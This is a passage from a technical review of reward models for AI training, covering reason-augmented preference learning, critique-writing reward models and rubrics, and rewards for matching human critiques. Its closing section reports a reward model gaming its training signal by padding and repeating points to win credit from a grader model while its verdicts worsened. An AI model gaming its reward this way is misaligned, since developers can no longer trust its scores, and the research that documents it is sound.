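In another image test, the coincidental feature was the background colour. The robot had to push a puck to a goal in two tasks, one with a wall in the way, and each task had four or five different reasons. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, plain comparisons scored 36.7% on the task without the wall and 22.7% on the task with it. The equality variant scored 71.3% and 76.0%, and the inequality variant 79.3% and 90.0%. Hwang and colleagues recommend the inequality variant when the reasons vary like this. If one comparison is decided by grip and the next by distance to the goal, requiring the rest of the reward to be equal each time removes differences that matter.

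### Fewer reasons, more comparisons

The researchers varied the amount of data in the two-task setting with numerical inputs. These are the accuracies on picking with swapped colours:

| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons only, both tasks | 57.3% | 62.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| Naive reason loss | 54.0% | 61.3% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equality | 73.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% |

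With 200 comparisons and their reasons, ReCouPLe outperformed an ordinary model with 2,000 comparisons. Between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, the ordinary model gained as much as ReCouPLe did, and the naive reason loss gained more, so the table doesn't really support Hwang and colleagues' claim that the other methods quickly hit a ceiling. On placing, ReCouPLe fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so small changes may be noise.

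ReCouPLe also worked when only 25% of the pairs had a reason. It used the ordinary comparison loss for the rest and scored 78.3% on picking, compared with 82.0% when every pair had a reason. This is encouraging because reasons are expensive to collect. But the same reason applied to every pair in this test, so the missing ones would have added no new information. Leaving out three quarters of the reasons could lower the score more when they vary from one comparison to the next.

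When the researchers replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases per task, accuracy on picking rose from 82.0% to 86.7%. The paraphrases included "cube is bigger", "smaller cube is not picked" and even "red cube is larger", which mentions the coincidental colour. The method therefore doesn't depend on one exact wording, but it may not be very sensitive to meaning. Yang and colleagues had to fine-tune T5 to get good results with requests such as "move faster" and "move slower", whereas ReCouPLe keeps T5 frozen. None of the paraphrases reversed the meaning, so the test doesn't show whether the model would treat "the cube is smaller" any differently.

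### Transfer to a new task

Reasons can also help a reward model on tasks it has never seen. Hwang and colleagues trained on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They then tested the model on picking and placing without a wall. Training on plain comparisons scored 54.7% and the naive reason loss 55.3%, both close to chance. ReCouPLe's equality variant scored 66.3% and its inequality variant 62.7%. This is a real improvement, but the model still got about a third of the choices wrong, and the test had only 100 pairs. ReCouPLe was also less accurate on one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall, where the two variants scored 84.3% and 82.3% and plain comparisons scored 89.3%.

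The workshop version held out the pushing task instead and reported a much larger gain, from 32.8% with comparisons to 78.9% with the inequality variant. The naive reason loss reached 69.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on splitting the vector. The baseline also looks broken, because it scored 32.7% on a task it had trained on, while a model trained only on that task scored 78.6%.

Given what Tien and colleagues found, accuracy on comparisons doesn't establish that a reward model is good. Hwang and colleagues therefore used their models to score stored trajectories and trained robots on the scored trajectories. On the new picking task, robots trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded up to twice as often as those trained with the baselines' rewards. Success correlated strongly (0.92) with the reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. However, this was an easier test than the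 one Tien and colleagues' robots failed, because a robot that learns only from stored trajectories has less opportunity to discover strange behaviour such as spinning.

### When the reason is wrong or incomplete

The reasons in all these experiments were correct because the researchers generated them from the true reward. In the cube tasks, every pair came with the same true sentence. In the puck tasks, a program calculated how much each component of the true reward contributed to the preference. It chose component j with probability proportional to exp(contribution of j) and looked up a sentence for it. The experiments did not collect reasons from people or use a real robot.

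The main reason also repeated words from the task description. "The cube is larger" explains choices in a task described as "pick up larger cube to target sphere". This overlap matters because r∥ contains the factor ψ·θ, which training can't change when T5 is frozen. If a user prefers a trajectory because it is quieter and the task description doesn't mention noise, ψ·θ could be close to zero. Then r∥ would also be close to zero unless the trajectory vectors became very large. If ψ·θ were negative, the reason loss would train the network to represent the preferred trajectory as having less of the stated quality. The experiments don't cover either case.

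A wrong reason can be worse than no reason. Suppose the person in the box example wants a large box but says "because it is red". The reason vector is now (0, 1), and size becomes part of the remainder. The equality loss pushes the difference in size towards zero, so the model learns to ignore the feature that matters. If both sizes get an entry of 1.5, the small red box scores 2.4 and the large blue one scores 1.2, a wider margin than before training.

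An incomplete reason does similar but smaller damage. If someone wants a box that is large and sturdy but mentions only size, the equality loss treats sturdiness as a coincidence. The inequality loss leaves it some influence, and comparisons in which the person does mention sturdiness could restore more. When Holk and colleagues trained a robot using only the comments about safety, it kept its distance from people more strongly than one trained without comments, which gives some idea of the effect selective reasons can have.

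Unlike Holk and colleagues' approach, ReCouPLe also cannot represent criticism of the preferred clip, because it assumes that the reason supports the choice. If someone complained that the robot in the preferred clip came too close to people, ReCouPLe would treat that complaint as the reason for choosing the clip.

Basu and colleagues simulated users whose feature answers ranged from perfect to completely random. The benefit shrank as the answers became more random, but even with completely random answers the program did about as well as with comparisons alone. The program assumes that people sometimes name the wrong feature, and random errors, unlike consistent ones, tend to cancel out over many questions. ReCouPLe makes no allowance for mistakes in the reasons.

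Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added a term that also trains the model to write the reason for each preference, using reasons that a language model had generated. Correct reasons seem to have counteracted one common coincidental feature, the length of an answer. In one dataset the preferred answers were longer on average, and training on the reasons cut the average length of the model's own answers from 2,066 to 1,299.

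The researchers then shuffled the reasons so that each was paired with a different comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained on these won less than 1% of the time against one trained on the original reasons. When they instead reversed the meaning of the reasons, the model won 10% of the time and lost 87%. Models trained on good reasons beat models trained without any only about 60% of the time, so the bad reasons were almost certainly worse than none. The shuffled reasons may have done harm partly by teaching the model to write text unrelated to the question. A reward model doesn't have to write anything, so the damage there might be smaller.

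Developers can test a stated reason before relying on it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, recommend targeted interventions to address the limits of data that developers only observe. In the box example, a developer could swap the colours and show the new pair to someone who said that size mattered. If that person chooses the small red box, the reason was probably wrong or incomplete. The developer can use the stated reason to choose the pair, so the check takes only one extra comparison.

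## Reward models that write a critique before they score

The methods so far needed something extra to connect comments with behaviour, such as a list of features or a collection of described trajectories. If the output is text, a language model can make most of that connection itself. Suppose someone writes in a critique that an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty. The model can read the critique alongside the answer and lower the score, even though nobody has defined a feature for historical dates. Language models can also write critiques, so developers can get one for every output without asking people to comment.

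Writing a critique can help a reward model score an answer, even though the critique adds no outside information. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that an ordinary reward model has to do all its reasoning in a single pass through the network. Writing a critique first lets the model work in steps, for example by redoing a calculation before it scores the answer. Another reason, from Wang and colleagues, is that a critique can deal with the particular question. A Bradley–Terry model learns weights that suit the dataset as a whole, so it may reward coincidental features. If most preferred answers are detailed or polite, it may reward detail and politeness even when a question calls for neither.

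### Scores and verdicts

Let x be the prompt, y an answer and c a critique. Reward models for text then come in three main designs:

| Design | What the model computes | What it has to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score the answer | r(x, y) | nothing |
| Score the answer and a critique | r(x, y, c) | one critique per answer |
| Write a verdict | P(A is better, given x, both answers and c) | one critique per pair |

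The first two use a scalar head, an added layer like the one Ziegler and colleagues put on GPT-2. The critique can come from a separate model, as in Ye and colleagues' work on synthetic critiques, or from the reward model itself. A model that writes a verdict needs no extra layer, because the verdict is the next word it generates. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that such a model can also judge a single answer in words, such as "3 out of 5".

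Scores are more convenient than pairwise verdicts for reinforcement learning, which needs a number for each output. They also make it easy to rank many answers. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 16 scores, or at least 15 pairwise verdicts.

### Critique-out-Loud

Ankner and colleagues start with prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, plus a critique of each answer by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. They train the reward model in three steps:

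1. Fine-tune a smaller Llama model to reproduce the larger model's critiques.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every answer in the training set, and replace the larger model's critiques with these.
3. Add a scalar head and train it on the answers together with the new critiques.

The loss in the last step is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ · critique loss,

where the plus signs mark the preferred answer and its critique, and the minus signs the rejected ones. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The second keeps the model practising its critiques, so that it doesn't forget how to write them while learning to score.

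Step 2 replaces the larger model's critiques with the reward model's own, even though the larger model's are better, because the larger model's critiques won't be available when the reward model is in use. Suppose that the larger model is right 95% of the time when it reports an error, and the smaller one only 70%. A scalar head trained on the larger model's critiques would learn to cut the score heavily whenever a critique mentions an error. In use, it would then give many correct answers low scores. Training on the model's own critiques lets the head learn how much to adjust the score given how reliable those critiques are.

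The researchers tested models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The models were more accurate than scalar models trained on the same comparisons, by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 points for the larger one. Skipping step 2 lowered accuracy by 5.60 points for the smaller model and 3.03 points for the larger one, which left the smaller model less accurate than its scalar counterpart.

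They also used the reward models for best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Llama-3-8B generated the answers, and a judge compared the selected ones with answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. With n set to 16, writing critiques raised the win rate by 1.84 points for the smaller reward model and 0.89 for the larger one. Skipping step 2 lowered the win rate by 3.31 and 1.56 points, which put both below the ordinary scalar models.

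Llama-3.1-405B chose the preferred answers, wrote the first critiques, and judged the best-of-n test. None of the feedback came from people. The scalar models learned only from Llama's choices, while the Critique-out-Loud models also learned from its critiques. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra training data the larger model provided, not from writing a critique before scoring.

Since critiques vary from one attempt to the next, the model can write several and average the resulting scores. Averaging up to 16 critiques raised accuracy only on reasoning, by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. It didn't improve best-of-n selection. Even on reasoning, accuracy rose consistently only for answers of one or two sentences, and it fell for longer answers after about eight critiques.

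### Filtering critiques with the labels

Developers of the strongest models have no larger model whose critiques they can train on. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains its reward model, Critic-RM, on self-generated critiques. The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score out of 10 with each. Each pair of answers is labelled with the preferred one, in most cases by a person, and stays in the training set only if that answer has the higher average score.

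A pair with average marks of 7.2 and 6.5 would pass this filter even if one critique gave the rejected answer a 9. The same language model therefore goes through the critiques again. In one version of Critic-RM, it marks each critique and keeps the best two for each answer, and in the other it merges the critiques into summaries.

The filter discards every pair on which the model's scores contradict the label. Some of those labels are probably mistakes, but others reflect preferences the model hasn't yet learned, so discarding those pairs removes the most useful training data. Even so, accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues trained without the filter, especially on difficult chat questions.

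Training combines two losses:

loss = λ · critique loss + (1 − λ) · comparison loss.

Repeated training on varied examples improves the model's critiques, but scalar heads tend to overfit after more than one pass through the data. So λ stays at 1 during the first of two passes, and the model trains only on writing critiques. During the second pass, λ falls linearly from 1 to 0.1. Keeping λ constant or training the score first gave worse results.

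Yu and colleagues also trained an ordinary scalar model and a Critique-out-Loud model on the same labels, starting from the same language model. These are their accuracies on RewardBench:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar head on the answer | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0% | 75.6% | 87.6% | 89.0% | 87.6% |
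| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

More than half of Critic-RM's gain comes from safety and none from ordinary chat, where the scalar model was already right 98% of the time. Averaging over 32 critiques raised Critic-RM's score by another half point. Critique-out-Loud gained only 1.2 points overall, far less than in its own paper, where the scalar model of the same size scored only about 77%, leaving more room for improvement.

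On CrossEval, a benchmark unlike the training data, Critic-RM scored 74.7% and the scalar model 70.1%. The original Llama model scored 71.8% when the researchers prompted it to judge the answers. Training a scalar head on the labels apparently weakened the model's judgement.

### Learning from right and wrong judgements

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Con-J, which writes a rationale and a verdict and has no scalar head. For each labelled pair of answers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes eight judgements, and the program uses the label to separate those with the right verdict from those with the wrong one. Because all eight may favour the same answer, leaving nothing to contrast, the program also tells the model which answer is better and asks it to justify that choice, once with a true hint and once with a false one.

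Direct preference optimisation then makes the right judgements more likely and the wrong ones less so:

loss = −ln σ(η · (g(right) − g(wrong))), where g(j) = ln(π(j) / π₀(j)).

Here π(j) is the probability that the model being trained writes judgement j, π₀(j) is the probability that the original model writes it, and η is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with judgements in place of outputs and η · g in place of the reward.

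The wrong judgements are essential. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is almost the same text as the opposite judgement. A model that only imitates correct judgements can learn the wording without learning when it applies. The researchers tested this on their own commercial datasets, with about 120,000 human-labelled pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for maths and code:

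| Model | Creative writing | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitating right judgements only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Scalar head, same labels | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Con-J beat the scalar model significantly only on creative writing. A written rationale helped surprisingly little in maths, where working through the steps should be most useful. The researchers suggest that the answers already contained the working. A 7-billion-parameter model may also have been too weak to find the errors.

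The rationales were more useful when the preferred answers in the training data happened to share an irrelevant feature. In a set of maths answers, the preferred answer was always the correct one, and GPT-4o rewrote some of the pairs so that the correct answer was also more conversational or longer. The researchers then tested the models on pairs with the opposite pattern, where the incorrect answer was more conversational or longer. Con-J was more accurate than the scalar model. It was also more accurate than a version of itself trained without rationales once the style pattern affected more than 20% of the training pairs, or the length pattern more than 33%. On unmodified test pairs, the versions with and without rationales did about equally well. So the rationales mainly protected against the bias, and Con-J's small lead over the scalar model on ordinary data may come from keeping the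 language model's usual output instead of training a new scalar head.

### Better verdicts, less consistent reasons

Ye, Li and colleagues also examined the rationales at five points in training, from 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgements. GPT-4o rated how correct each rationale was and how well it supported the verdict. As the verdicts became more accurate, the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the verdicts.

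In one example, soldiers have to build a line 2,000 metres long and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The question is how much they must build on each of the last two days. One answer is 700 metres and the other is 475, which is correct. Con-J chose 475, but its rationale described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and the right one as slightly simplified, and didn't mention the arithmetic error in the wrong answer.

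The researchers suspect that the verdicts improved faster because the labels supervise only the verdicts. The hints may contribute too, since they train the model to justify an answer it has been told to prefer. The ratings are somewhat uncertain because they come from one language model. The researchers also left out questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label, so the sample probably underrepresents hard cases.

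As another check, they gave the rationales to the untrained model, which then chose the right answer more often. Rationales from later in training helped more. But a rationale usually reveals which answer its author prefers, so the untrained model could have improved by copying that preference, regardless of the reasons given.

### Rubrics

Whereas a critique applies to one answer or one pair, a rubric is a list of criteria for judging any answer to a given prompt, so a developer can write it once and reuse it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive rubrics from comparisons in *OpenRubrics*. They show a language model the prompt, both answers and which one won, then ask for criteria that would explain the choice. Some criteria are hard rules stated outright in the prompt, and others are general principles such as sound reasoning.

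The same model then judges the pair using the rubric but not the label. If it picks the wrong answer, the researchers discard the rubric. They use the rest to train two models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that applies it. Because the first model never sees the answers, it can't adapt the criteria to suit one of them, and it also can't add a criterion for a fault that nobody would have expected.

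The method works well when a prompt contains explicit requirements. One test prompt asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. The method's reward model, Rubric-RM, chose the answer that met this limit, which the rubric listed as a hard rule. Two other reward models wrote long assessments and chose an answer that broke the limit.

Checking a rubric against the label has the same weakness as the filter that Hancock and colleagues applied to their parsed explanations. If the winning box is large and red, a rubric passes whether it favors red boxes or large ones. *CDRRM* (2026) tries to make the criteria more specific by having a model profile each answer, then deriving the rubric from the differences between the profiles, but it still uses agreement with the label as the final check.

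The 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% across a range of benchmarks. Its base model scored 57.7% when prompted to write and apply rubrics without training, and the best similar-sized reward model that reasons in free text scored 61.7%. These figures don't include a scalar model trained on the same labels.

Liu and colleagues compared Rubric-RM with two existing scalar models by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on preferences from each. The Qwen model's score on a test of following formatting instructions rose from 77.3 to 79.5 with Rubric-RM and fell to 76.0 with either scalar model. On open-ended requests, it scored only slightly higher with Rubric-RM (48.6) than with the better scalar model (47.9). The scalar models were trained on different data from Rubric-RM, so these results are only indirect evidence for rubrics.

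A reused rubric may also become less useful over time. *Rubricon* (2026) warns that machine-written rubrics can omit important criteria or include vague ones. It adds that researchers have rarely checked whether rubrics can still rank answers from stronger, later models. A rubric built from today's errors may give every answer full marks once models stop making those errors.

### What people contribute

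In nearly all of this work, a language model writes the critiques and rubrics, and people supply at most the comparison labels. Sometimes the labels don't come from people either, as in Liu and colleagues' training data, which includes AI ratings, rankings by other reward models and automatic formatting checks. Li and colleagues are an exception because they use human-written critiques as training targets.

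The annotator provides at most one bit of information per pair, however long the critique is. The rest of the information in the critique comes from what the language model learned earlier. Critic-RM uses the annotator's bit to decide whether a pair stays in the training set, and Con-J uses it to sort judgements.

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) uses the bit more directly. It treats the written reasoning c as an unobserved step between the answers and the preference:

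P(A preferred to B) = sum over c of P(c) · P(A preferred to B, given c).

Training then makes the human choices likely under this formula. This favours reasoning that leads to the annotator's choice and gives more weight to pairs the model currently gets wrong. But a critique can lead to the right choice for a reason the annotator never had.

This can help if the language model's training already covers much of what makes an answer good, as it does for arithmetic or safety. For a personal or unusual preference, the model is more likely to produce a conventional reason, as GPT-4 did in PREDILECT.

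### When writing first is worth the cost

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison. Its model gives an immediate one-word verdict, writes a short reflection, and then gives a final verdict. Reinforcement learning trains the model with a reward of +1 if the final verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Each training pair appears twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B, so the model can't succeed by always repeating its first verdict.

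The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested several kinds of training on the same preference data. The table gives average accuracy over three benchmarks:

| Training | Immediate verdict | After writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| Imitating correct verdicts | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| CAMEL | 76.8% | 82.9% |

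Writing a critique raises CAMEL's accuracy by 6.1 points over its first verdict, but this overstates the critique's value because CAMEL's reinforcement learning doesn't train the first verdict. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave a better immediate verdict, which CAMEL's verdict after a critique beats by 3.7 points on average. Most of this lead comes from JudgeBench, a reasoning-heavy benchmark, where CAMEL scored 71.6% and the other model 62.9%. The lead was 1.6 points on RewardBench and 0.7 on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences. Writing a critique also did little for the model that had only learned to imitate correct verdicts, so models seem to need training in how to use what they write.

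An immediate verdict and a scalar score both come from a single pass through the network, but they aren't quite the same. The best scalar model in the study had 70 billion parameters and was trained on different data from CAMEL. It scored higher than CAMEL on RewardBench (95.1% to 92.8%), but lower on RM-Bench (73.8% to 84.2%) and JudgeBench (70.2% to 71.6%).

Along with the results for Critic-RM and Con-J, this suggests that writing a critique first helps most on pairs that a model gets wrong when it judges quickly, and when the training data has misleading patterns. It adds little or nothing on easy pairs. All of these comparisons use open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters, and the results could differ for today's much stronger models.

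The extra computation that critiques require is easier to establish. A scalar model writes nothing, and a model that gives its verdict immediately writes a single token (a word or part of a word). One of the 32-billion-parameter models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison wrote about 900 to 1,100 tokens per judgement. At that rate, a million judgements in a reinforcement learning run would require about a billion tokens, and the model has to produce the tokens within each judgement one after another. Averaging over 32 critiques per judgement would multiply that total by 32.

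CAMEL reduces the cost by writing only when its first verdict is uncertain. It measures confidence as

|ln(P(A) / P(B))|,

which corresponds to the gap between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. With the threshold at 5, the model skips the reflection only if it gives one verdict a probability of at least 99.3%. This version averaged 81.1%, so it kept about 70% of the gain from always writing.

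Rubrics can also save time. On 100 test prompts, Rubric-RM took 131 seconds, compared with 171 to 260 seconds for the similar-sized models that reason at length. One reward model that writes much less took only 26 seconds, but its average accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM. Rubric-RM's time includes writing a new rubric for every prompt, so a developer who compares many answers to the same prompt can save more time by storing the rubric and reusing it.

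## Training a reward model's critiques to match human ones

Most generative reward models, including CAMEL, train on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final verdict matches the human label. Wang and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that this reward also reinforces bad critiques, because a model can easily guess the right verdict between two answers. In one of their examples, the question is what caused the French Revolution. The human annotator prefers answer A because answer B contains historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the king's weakness. The reward model also picks A, but its critique describes both answers as factually correct and praises A for its structure. Because the verdict is right, training makes this critique more likely.

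To fix this, they add a process reward, which depends on whether the critique behind the verdict is sound. (In work on mathematics, the term usually means a reward for each step of a solution.) They judge soundness by comparing the critique with what a person wrote about the same two answers.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

To see how common the problem is, Wang and colleagues had several models judge pairs of answers that people had already compared and commented on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each model's critiques against the human comments.

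| Model | Accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Flawed critiques with a right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | about 58% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 44.2% | about 45% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It assumes that every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, which the researchers found to be nearly true. On that assumption, a model with a flawed critique still reached the right verdict about half the time.

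The researchers ran the same kind of check on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that models almost never reached the right answer through an invalid solution. A wrong method could produce any number, so it rarely produces the right one. It can more easily lead to the right answer on a multiple-choice question, so developers who train models on mathematics often remove these questions or rewrite them without the options. They can't do the same with comparisons, which always have two possible winners.

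The check on critiques was stricter, though, because a critique counted as sound only if it resembled the human comments, whereas many different solutions to a mathematics problem can be valid.

### The comments in HelpSteer3

The human comments come from HelpSteer3, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025. To build it, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) used 17 language models to answer prompts that people had sent to chatbots. More than 6,400 annotators then compared pairs of answers, rating one anywhere from "slightly better" to "much better" than the other. Those who judged code needed work experience in software, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model.

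Each annotator also justified the choice in 10 to 50 words and was told to avoid vague statements. About half of the justifications contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", and about half contain one related to clarity or relevance. Nearly a third mention length or detail. Guidelines seem to influence what people mention. The annotators who judged code were told to check that the program had enough comments, and they mentioned length and detail more often than the others.

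At least three people judged every pair. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed best and dropped the pair if even these were more than two points apart, which left 40,476 pairs. The remaining scores agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the filtering accounts for some of that agreement. The kappa also measures agreement about which answer is better, and two people can prefer the same answer for different reasons.

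NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page shows how uneven annotators' comments are. In one example, a user wants a program that scrambles a sentence. All three annotators prefer the first answer, but one of them says only that it needs some improvements and is closer to the expected result, which gives a reward model very little to match. Longer comments on the same answer, in a separate part of the dataset, contradict one another. One annotator writes that the program inserts the wrong letter, another that it fails to reverse the words and ignores the 20-word limit, and a third that the code is fully correct. The second annotator is mistaken, because the program does reverse the words and check the limit.

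### Rewarding overlap with the human critique

During training, Wang and colleagues use GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare critiques. It picks out the core points of the human critique and of the model's critique, meaning reasons strong enough to justify the choice on their own. It then counts the matches. Two points match only if they make the same claim about the same answer, and each point can match only once. The overlap is the F1 score,

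F1 = 2 × matches / (human points + model points).

Suppose the human critique has two core points and the model's has three. The overlap is 4/5, or 0.8, if two points match and 2/5, or 0.4, if only one does. If the person identified a fatal error, such as a crucial false statement, that error is the only human point that counts. A model critique that names the error and one other core point then scores 2/3, while one that names the error and two others scores 0.5.

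The reward for each attempt is

- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5,
- 1 if the verdict is right and the overlap is 0.5 or less,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- −1 if the output doesn't follow the required format.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus for a sound critique. Because the overlap must exceed 0.5, the critique that identified the fatal error but added two more core points gets no bonus, even if both added points are valid.

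The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same pair and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose that one of four attempts has a sound critique and the right verdict, two have the right verdict but unsound critiques, and one has the wrong verdict. With λ = 1, the process reward changes the advantages as follows:

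| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with process reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Unsound, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsound, right verdict | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.41 |

The outcome reward reinforces all three right verdicts equally. With the process reward, only the sound attempt has a positive advantage.

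Lucky guesses don't always lose their advantage, however. An attempt with an unsound critique and a right verdict has a reward of 1, which is above the group mean whenever

number of wrong verdicts > λ × number of sound attempts.

If a group of four critiques on a hard pair contains two wrong verdicts, one lucky guess and one sound attempt, the guess still gets a positive advantage. The process reward therefore filters out guesses best on pairs that the model already judges fairly well. It also helps when all four verdicts are right, because the model would learn nothing from the identical outcome rewards alone, while the process reward still separates sound critiques from unsound ones.

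### Predicting the reward where nobody wrote a critique

Most preference datasets contain only labels. Wang and colleagues trained on 164,062 pairs, of which 36,255 (22%) had human critiques. For the rest, they used a second model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward that comparing the generated critique with a human one would have given. The MetaRM is a copy of the reward model with an output layer that returns one number, and its input is the prompt, both answers and the generated critique. They trained it on the pairs with human critiques by minimising the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward.

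On a pair without a human critique, a wrong verdict still earns 0, and a right one earns

1 + max(0, prediction − 1).

When an attempt's verdict matches the label, the attempt earns at least 1. The MetaRM can only raise that reward, so a prediction of 1.7 earns 1.7 and a prediction of 0.6 still earns 1.

A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate during training because the reward model's critiques change and the MetaRM has seen only early ones. So at each step, the researchers first compare new critiques with the human ones and update the MetaRM on the results. The updated MetaRM then scores the pairs that have no human critiques.

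They tested the idea by splitting HelpSteer3 in half and hiding the human critiques in one half. These are the average accuracies over seven benchmarks for two small models:

| Reward on the half without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right or wrong verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM's prediction alone, ignoring the label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

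Having a MetaRM matters more than updating it, since updating it adds less than a point. Updating it too aggressively lowered the Qwen model's score to 54.1%, below its score with a fixed MetaRM. Ignoring the label worked for only one of the two models. The other model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

In the first row, using human critiques on one half of the data and only labels on the other gave lower accuracy than using only labels throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, since lucky guesses are rewarded more on one half than on the other. With the updated MetaRM, training on half the human critiques worked about as well as training on all of them. Both halves came from HelpSteer3, though, so this test didn't expose the MetaRM to unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

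### What the bonus was worth

For the main experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full mixture and then repeated the training with parts of the method changed. The published average for the full method is 64.8%, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4%. The averages for the other versions do match their scores, so the table uses the recalculated figure:

| Version | Average accuracy |
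| --- | --- |
| Full method | 63.4% |
| No process reward | 61.6% |
| Process reward for wrong verdicts too | 62.8% |
| MetaRM also trained on pairs without human critiques | 63.3% |

The process reward therefore adds about 1.9 points instead of the 3.2 that the published averages imply. It improves scores on every benchmark, by between 0.4 points on LitBench, which covers creative writing, and 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The other two design choices made little difference to the final scores. Withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts may still be worthwhile, because without this rule the critiques stopped improving late in training.

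A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the better of two existing reward models that started from the same language model and trained on outcomes alone. The smaller version did less well against scalar reward models. One such reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7%, but it started from a different language model.

The critiques changed more than the verdicts. On the validation set, the model trained with human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the model trained on outcomes used 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, and words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

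The difference was also larger when the researchers used each reward model to train another language model. Four strong language models judged the two resulting models' answers against each other. The model trained with human-like critiques won 52% of the comparisons on average and lost 39%. Its lead ranged from 5 percentage points with one judge to 23 with another, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. Its answers were shorter, so it didn't win because the judges favored longer answers.

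In a further test, each reward model picked the best of eight answers. On programming problems, the model trained with human critiques picked a correct answer 86.0% of the time. The outcome-trained model did so 75.0% of the time, slightly less than the 77.1% for answers without selection. On mathematics, the difference was much smaller, 67.6% against 66.0%.

Comparing critiques and updating the MetaRM modestly lengthened each training step, by 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one, when the comparisons ran alongside the generation of new attempts. The method also required paying for GPT-5-mini. After training, the reward model works without the MetaRM or human critiques.

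### Gaming the overlap

The researchers first measured the overlap between the model's critique and the human's by recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique covers. The reward model learned to list as many points as possible, since each extra point might match one of the human's and couldn't lower the score. Its training reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell. F1 penalizes this because unmatched points increase its denominator. If the human makes two points and the model lists ten, including both of the human's, recall is 1 but F1 is only 0.33.

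F1 didn't stop the gaming entirely. In long training runs, the model began writing extremely long critiques that repeated the same point. Its process reward rose while its verdicts got worse, apparently because GPT-5-mini was giving credit for the repetitions. The researchers then instructed GPT-5-mini to give an overlap of 0 to any critique that makes the same point several times. This fixed the problem, but a model trained against another model's judgement may learn to exploit other weaknesses in it.

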